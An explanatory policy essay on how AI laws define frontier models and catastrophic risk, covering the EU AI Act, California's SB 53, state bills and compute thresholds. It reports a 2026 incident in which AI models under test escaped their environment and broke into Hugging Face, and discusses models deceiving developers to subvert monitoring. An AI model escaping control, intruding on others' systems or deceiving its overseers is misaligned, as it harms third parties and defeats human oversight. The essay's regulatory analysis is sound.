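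Lawmakers and researchers also differ on timing. A regulator needs a definite moment for a duty to begin, such as before training or before release. Many researchers think that assessing a system at a single moment provides too little information. An article in Tech Policy Press, by someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023, compares AI testing with chip manufacturing. If manufacturers test a silicon wafer only at the end, they learn that it failed, but measuring at every step lets them find out which step went wrong while they can still act. The article argues that evaluation of frontier AI is still largely an end-of-line test.

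A test result from before release can also become misleading afterwards, because other firms adapt the model, users find new ways of prompting it, and its behaviour changes in ways that are hard to predict. Narrow tools have this problem too. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in tests but failed in hospitals.

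The AI Act partly addresses this concern. Fry explains that a high-risk system has to go through the assessment again if it undergoes a "substantial change". The original verdict can therefore be revised, as a researcher would revise it, but only after somebody has decided which changes are substantial.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Any limit on risk reflects moral judgements as well as measurements. Koessler and colleagues mention, for example, that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

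For frontier AI, companies have mostly made such decisions themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments said they intended to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies promised at the same summit to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the context of use or other factors, which gave them a lot of freedom over both the measure and the limit. Google had pledged in 2018 to go ahead with risky applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues count as a threshold, though a very vague one. OpenAI has acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and has called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification.

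In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after launch, citing national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique that worried officials was not dangerous, that rival models could do the same, and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The comparison with rival models is an argument about marginal risk. Officials might accept that Fable 5 added little to the existing risk and still think the total risk was too high. The two sides had no agreed baseline or limit, and according to the article there was "no neutral way to settle it".

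### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

Some researchers think the debate pays too much attention to models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than models do, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

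They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping dangerous models off the market or training them to behave well can protect society only partly, so it must also become better at withstanding harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models have improved fast on these. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A capability threshold based on easily checked tasks could therefore overstate what a model can do in practice. This may be less true for cyberattacks, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked.

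The case for resilience is sound even if researchers never agree on how dangerous a given model is, because good backups make a hospital safer against any attacker. But it gives lawmakers little help with scope, since even if they accept it, they still have to decide which developers must report an incident.

### The call for a scientific consensus

Lawmakers could make better use of research if researchers agreed more often, or at least said clearly where they disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus on what it means. The *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, summarises the evidence. Bommasani found no established process for reaching a consensus and proposed that the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, should start one.

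The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms, each tied to a range of probabilities, and may describe competing interpretations. Researchers could use the same method to state that AI models with a certain test result are "likely" to help a novice with a certain step of an attack, where "likely" means a fixed range of probabilities.

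Bommasani's proposal covers AI policy in general, but a related one addresses thresholds more directly. Wang and colleagues cite a call by Bommasani and others for plans that set out how government would respond to particular conditions, such as a model reaching a specific capability. If scientists agreed on those conditions beforehand, officials could write them into law.

The climate example also suggests how researchers and lawmakers might divide the work. Scientists described what different amounts of warming would do, and governments chose the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C. Danger does not suddenly begin at that temperature, or at a particular amount of training compute.

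Copying this poses difficulties. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, and many people from industry attend, though Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews. Speed is a bigger problem. The IPCC publishes a major assessment about every five years, while frontier AI releases are six months apart, according to the article in Tech Policy Press. A consensus on which models are dangerous could be several generations old by the time it was published, though agreement on how to measure danger would probably last longer.

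So far, researchers have found it easier to agree on what to study. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out international research priorities that include evaluating AI systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and strengthening society's resilience. The agenda accommodates both researchers who start from capabilities and those who start from social context.

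### Why was no standard ready?

The dispute over Fable 5 raised the awkward question of why people who had warned about AI for years had not prepared a standard for governments to use, if they expected governments to intervene one day. A law can require a safety measure only after somebody has described it precisely enough for a company to follow and an inspector to check.

Some people in industry went further and blamed the warnings for the government's tougher line. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* names the investor Marc Andreessen among them but disagrees, attributing the Trump administration's actions to the progress of AI itself. It says people in AI policy had spent three years discussing how to inform governments early so that governments would not overreact later. But the essay concedes that everyone involved could have done better, and says there is "no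 timeline" for a safety standard that would satisfy the administration.

In the statement Fortune reported, company researchers similarly admitted that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

According to a more optimistic commentary from the think tank AEI, the technical core of a shared standard is already in draft. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed scoring models' risks roughly as security experts score software flaws. The government's own effort began, according to the Tech Policy Press article, with a consortium of more than 200 organisations that developed shared practices on subjects such as child safety and biodefence. Its mandate, though, came from an executive order written for much less capable models.

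Researchers bear some responsibility for the lack of agreed tests, since designing tests is their job. But they could not have supplied the whole standard, because a rule that keeps a model off the market also needs a limit on risk, and neither Congress nor the administration had told them how much the public should accept. Under the companies' scoring proposal, officials would still have to choose the score at which a developer must withhold its model.

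## What happens when a law states the risk directly?

Some laws state the risk directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order referred to tasks that "pose a serious risk" to the country, the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in casualties and dollars. In practice, a compute threshold determines which models all three cover. The risk language mainly determines what a covered company has to look for, guard against and report. To enforce such a duty, an official has to prove that the facts fit that language. When AI models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California concluded that its law did not require a report.

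### Biden's "dual-use foundation models"

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the federal government their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Parts of the definition were easy to check. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), be trained on broad data and work in many contexts.

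Under the harder requirement, the model had to show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

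An official could test a finished model on such tasks but would then have to defend an interpretation of "high", "substantially" and "easily". For example, the official might have to decide whether a model's safeguards are easy to remove if two engineers need a month to do it. The duty also applied to companies that only intended to develop such a model, so the official might have had to prove all this about a model that did not exist yet.

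The definition used the word "risk" but described a capability. It left out who could use the model and how likely they were to misuse it, and a model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards. Ignoring safeguards is defensible, because people often find ways around them.

The order postponed the question of what "serious risk" meant by applying a compute threshold until the Secretary of Commerce wrote technical conditions for the reporting duty. As a result, no company's duty to report ever depended on the meaning of that phrase.

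### "Systemic risk" in the EU

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means through the many products that other firms build on the models. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate its internal market, which helps explain why the definition mentions the market alongside public health.

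An official who had only this definition would struggle to apply "specific to". For example, an advanced model writes phishing emails well, but so do much weaker ones, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The definition also gives no numbers for "significant" or "at scale".

The Act spares officials most of this work by shifting the burden of proof from them to the company. It presumes that a model above its compute line has high-impact capabilities, and the company must then notify the European Commission. The company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject its arguments. The company has to produce the evidence, so uncertainty about the risk counts against it.

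Once the Act covers a model, its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act doesn't list them, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four that every company signing its safety chapter has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

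Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only these four are compulsory in every case. The Code is voluntary, though a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Naming the risks reduces disagreement about what "systemic" covers, but companies still decide how much of each risk is too much. Under the Code, they write their own criteria, usually as levels of capability, and judge whether their models meet them. Two companies could set different levels for help with biological weapons and both follow the Code.

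### "Catastrophic risk" in California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much more specific. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

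- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

This resembles the risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues describe because it uses figures, but the figures cover only severity. The law describes probability, the other half of risk, only with the words "foreseeable" and "material".

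The word "foreseeable" raises the question of who should have foreseen the harm. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a developer could not escape liability simply by failing to look for risks. But experts may disagree about what a reasonable developer would expect from a technology this new.

"Material" is vaguer. A one-in-ten chance of killing 51 people is surely material and a one-in-a-trillion chance surely isn't, but the law sets no threshold between them. Other industries don't agree on a limit that a court could borrow, either.

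The phrase "materially contribute" adds a dispute about causation. If a terrorist uses a chatbot for planning but learns the laboratory work elsewhere, prosecutors and the developer will disagree about how much the chatbot mattered. The law settles one version of this dispute by excluding information that people could find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is a test of marginal risk relative to those other sources, so a company can't defend its model by pointing out that a competitor's would have given the same answer.

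The phrase "single incident" excludes a lot of damage. If criminals used a model in 500 separate ransomware attacks that cost $4 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the figure in the law. Officials might call the attacks one incident if a single gang carried them out, so whether the damage qualified would depend more on how a court counts incidents than on which model the gang used. The requirement about human oversight excludes even more. A cyberattack that criminals plan and direct does not qualify under the second item, however much a model helps them. Most of the damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated for Claude Mythos Preview comes from crimes of this kind.

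SB 53 uses this definition in several places. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false statement about these risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Whistleblower protections for safety staff also refer to catastrophic risk.

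An official enforcing these duties would rarely have to prove that a catastrophic risk existed. It would be easier to show that a company published no framework or did not follow the one it had. The framework must describe the company's own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". So a law that states the risk directly still relies on capability as a proxy, but each company chooses the test and the level.

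### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended a similar federal prohibition so that the public would have some recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

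To apply that prohibition, a New York official would have had to prove how likely a disaster was and that this likelihood was unreasonable, presumably by weighing it against the model's benefits. Nobody can yet estimate the likelihood reliably. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53, including the figure of more than 50 people. Illinois also modeled its law, SB 315, on SB 53, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

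The change from 100 to 50 probably makes little difference, because companies apply the figure to hypothetical disasters, and no one can forecast the casualties of an imagined attack to within a factor of two. A scenario bad enough to threaten 51 people will usually threaten 100.

### What developers must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The table shows the four kinds of incident and how they apply to the break-in of July 2026.

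| Kind of incident | What it requires | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm, on the natural reading above the law's figures | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
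| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm, but the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Three of the four categories of incident that must be reported under SB 53 apply only after somebody has suffered harm. In aviation, by contrast, airlines report near misses so that regulators can act before a crash. The limit to actual harm was added to the bill late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill passed, lists it among the supporters' concessions to opponents, describing it as limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

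### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI made its own incident public. California's law had not required it to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

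Accounts differ on how clearly the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The state said that it did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, calls it "unclear" whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met the threshold. OpenAI's response suggested that the law did not cover models still in training or testing.

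The text of SB 53 does not support that last explanation, because the legislature plainly had unreleased models in mind. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, and the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model. The duty to report incidents does not mention deployment. It applies to any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved a model's internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers development and storage.

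Whether the two models passed the compute line is less certain, because that depends on how much computation OpenAI had used to train them. SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, and it only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the line. Its wording also leaves a small gap. A developer is covered as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but the model itself qualifies only if it "was trained" with enough compute, so a model that escaped halfway through training might not count yet. But the largest training runs had probably passed the line a year earlier, and neither the state's reported position nor OpenAI's request depends on it.

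The harm definition is enough to explain the result. Even if OpenAI had already released both models and both had been far above the compute threshold, the first three categories would not have applied, because there was no known death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

The remaining category, deception, is probably the best reason for calling the matter unclear. An official relying on it would have to prove that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI itself. Showing that they deceived or attacked Hugging Face would not be enough. The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The models were under test, but a test of one ability is not necessarily designed to elicit deception, so this exception may not have applied. Finally, the official would have to show that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of a disaster with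 more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A company could reply that an escape that hurt nobody is weak evidence of such a risk. I would be surprised if many companies reported themselves under this category while a reasonable lawyer could argue that it didn't apply.

### OpenAI's request and a lawsuit

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that no major AI company had called for changes to the law before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the request followed directly from the break-in. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's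 confidential information.

Under this wording, an official could act if the conduct could have exposed something confidential, without waiting for a death or even a leak. But the proposal follows the Hugging Face case so closely that it might not cover the next incident. It would exclude a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any records. It would also exclude a model that attacked only its own developer, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal controls.

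The gap in SB 53 did not shield OpenAI from other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued in November. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A ruling could help clarify what "foreseeable" means for AI developers, but the court would be judging with hindsight, while SB 53 expects companies to recognise a risk before anything has gone wrong.

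### The state's November report

In September, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. Under them, the state would require reports of more kinds of incident, set baseline safety standards itself, and make companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

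In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described the proposals on incident reporting as very close to ideal. He also warned that "a lot depends on leg-text-level details", meaning the exact wording of the legislation. For example, California's SB 53 already required serious incidents to be reported, but a few words about death and injury kept that duty from applying.

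### Assembly Bill 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 on December 7. It would lower the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because no one is known to have been injured. To cover such cases, the bill would also expand the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report them instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

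The lower figure matters more for what companies must consider in advance. A developer that thinks its model might attack a hospital on its own and cause two or three deaths can now leave this out of its assessment of catastrophic risk. AB 1 would require the developer to include it, and to complete the assessment before using the model internally as well as before releasing it. Officials would also have an easier case, since they could point to a plausible way for one person to die without estimating the size of a disaster.

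The drawback is that the law would depend much more on the word "material". When millions of people use a model, a small chance of a single death is nearly always foreseeable, and the law would still set no number for how small a chance a company may ignore. The three kinds of conduct in the definition would exclude most ordinary accidents. Even so, companies and officials would probably argue less about severity and more about probability, which is harder to measure.

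Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses the bill on the assumption that legislators will fix its technical problems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revised FRONTIER Act in Congress has a similar new category. This changes the meaning of "catastrophic risk", because self-improvement is a hazard rather than a harm. An official would not need a casualty figure, and the argument would shift to how much of the work the AI had done. If a statute copied the governor's phrase "without human input", a company might avoid the provision by having an engineer approve each step.

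AB 1 would cover more companies and more incidents, partly by lowering the compute threshold. Bonta is a co-sponsor, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, supports amending the current law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly with the legislature, which returns in January. However, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

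### Should companies define the risk?

Critics of both the European and the Californian approach object that the law names a risk but lets companies decide what counts as that risk. Becerra, for example, argues that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". The Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer can therefore choose a threshold that it expects its next model to stay below. If it later changes the threshold, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

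Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon be outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, adds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work. The report argues that the law's purpose is to produce evidence that later laws can build on.

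This is a reasonable defence of broad wording in the duty to assess risks. A list of tests from 2024 would be little use now, while a duty to assess "catastrophic risk" can cover tests that nobody had designed when the law passed. But the requirement of death or bodily injury, the part of SB 53 that failed in 2026, was one of the law's least flexible. A looser phrase such as "serious incident" would have let officials ask for a report on Hugging Face, but companies would have had to guess what else it covered.

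That drawback is probably acceptable for reporting. An unnecessary report takes some of a developer's staff time, and the state keeps it confidential, whereas an unnecessary ban could cost billions of dollars. It therefore makes sense to require reports at a much lower level of harm than would justify stopping a release. Supporters of SB 53 have particular reason to want this, because the law exists to gather evidence and cannot do so if the government never learns of the most informative incidents. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

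SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

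## Why do laws count training compute, and how does the count work?

Laws most often define frontier models by training compute, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, which compares compute to the number of times the beads move during a calculation on an abacus. Legislators chose this test mainly for practical reasons. Developers have to plan their compute anyway, and a company that cuts it to escape a law usually ends up with a worse model.

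### The case for compute

The technical argument for counting compute rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have measured in how models improve as they grow. They relate training compute to a model's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. The relationship is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, scaling laws also describe the best way to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Practical abilities improve less predictably, and researchers disagree about how closely any of this tracks danger.

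*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute in law. One of its main reasons is that companies work out how much compute they will need before a large training run, because such a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore impose duties before training starts, such as securing the data centre against theft of the model's weights. The EU's AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

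Compute is also hard to game. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but training the same model with less compute weakens it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since the model ends up below the threshold either way.

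Small developers mostly fall below compute thresholds because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Their estimates cover only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic, and exclude staff and experiments. Few university laboratories could afford the larger run, although more developers will gradually be able to as chip prices fall.

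### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and capability is an imperfect guide to risk. They conclude that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A company that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the company needs.

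Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under this scheme it would tell the regulator, secure the weights as a precaution, and test the finished model for abilities such as helping with biological weapons. If the tests found nothing worrying, the company could drop precautions that had proved unnecessary. If the model gave serious help with such weapons, the company would have to restrict access or add other safeguards. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies ecological risks in a similar order. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

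Many AI rules would not use the compute filter. Heim and Koessler think that rules against hiring discrimination should depend on how people use a system, that copyright and privacy duties should apply to general-purpose models of any size, and that liability after an accident should not depend on compute.

Their argument is a much stronger defense of covering too many models than of missing some. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork, but a law that uses compute as a filter still needs another way to cover the small, dangerous models that worried Governor Newsom. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

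The filter also needs a serious second stage. Heim and Koessler think both the AI Act and President Biden's executive order mostly used compute as they recommend. The Act goes a little further than scrutiny by also requiring companies to reduce the risks of any model in the category, though what they must do depends on the results of their assessments. California's SB 53 leaves more of the second stage to the companies.

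### Six operations per parameter per token

The standard formula for a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

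Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The same model would need only about 4.2 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, and about 42 trillion to reach 10^26.

Because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, a small model can use more compute than a bigger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. Another model had more than six times as many parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

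The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each token. For these models, P should be the number of parameters used for each token. If the example model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

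### Counting chips instead

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. The Commission's second formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second (close to the figure the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100), would together perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second at 50% utilisation. At that rate, training the example model would take about 83 days.

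This second method lets outsiders check a developer's figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can monitor how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. But such a company may know only the first three numbers. In the example, these give a ceiling of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would show that the run stayed below 10^26. They would also make it very likely that the run passed 10^25, because the developer would have to use less than 14% of the chips' capacity to stay under. The ceiling would not be enough to decide a closer case, and if a developer owns its data centres, there is no rental company to supply the numbers.

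### Which laws would cover the example?

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds both EU thresholds, 10^23 for general-purpose models and 10^25 for systemic risk, but falls below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. New York and Illinois based their own laws on SB 53, and South Korea's rules and the revoked Biden order also set a threshold of 10^26. The developer could therefore have to assess systemic risks under EU law but have no obligations under SB 53 for that model.

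The developer could try to rebut the EU's presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not treat these capabilities as a fixed level. Since the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, the developer could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. It would need evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training had not finished, and the Commission would consider how far the model's compute exceeded the threshold. The Commission would reject an argument that safeguards had made a highly capable model safe, because the Act requires safeguards for such models.

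The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. They end if the Commission accepts the argument, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially. These arguments may become common. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

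### Compute thresholds in December 2026

Thresholds differ in their legal effect. A threshold is sufficient if crossing it brings a model or its developer under the law, and necessary if the law covers nothing below it. If it is rebuttable, crossing it creates a presumption that the law applies, which the company can try to overturn.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
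| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Sufficient unless rebutted; not necessary |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | In use, but not legally binding | Indicative only; neither sufficient nor necessary |
| US Executive Order 14110, models in general | More than 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Was sufficient and necessary for reporting, as an interim test |
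| The same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 | Revoked in January 2025 | Was sufficient for reporting, as an interim test |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Necessary; sufficient for basic duties if the model is a foundation model, while others also depend on revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26, as in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Necessary; the main duties also depend on revenue |
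| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26, as in California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Necessary; the main duties also depend on revenue |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | In force since January 22, 2026 | Necessary, and apparently sufficient |
| US FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | Not law; since revised | Necessary; sufficient for basic duties if the model is a foundation model |
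| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 | Introduced in 2025, not law | Necessary and sufficient |

The EU uses its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, a question that comes before those addressed by the other thresholds in the table. The Commission could not list every task that such a model should perform, so it chose the compute typically needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold exceptionally qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks well. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the draft threshold was ten times lower. The Commission explains that several models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research non-profits,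 which it decided were not typical of what the Act should cover. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold in July 2026.

The Biden order's threshold for models trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Such a model learns a much narrower subject than a chatbot does, so it can presumably become useful to a weapons designer with much less compute. None of the later thresholds in the table is lowered for these models.

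Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the South Korean threshold based on the law's draft decree. A system that crosses the threshold is considered "high-performance AI", and its operator may have to manage risks throughout the system's life. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the government would adopt the decree largely as drafted and temporarily suspend fines. The law and decree took effect in January, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

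Two of the American federal bills set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses this figure, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that crossing the threshold would trigger the basic reporting duties from that day, whatever the company's revenue. The other bill would count any system trained with more than 10^26 operations as "advanced", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

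Congress is also considering a bill that could let the government cap compute directly, instead of using it only to decide whom the law covers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government make companies accept limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is one of the main inputs.

### What counts as training?

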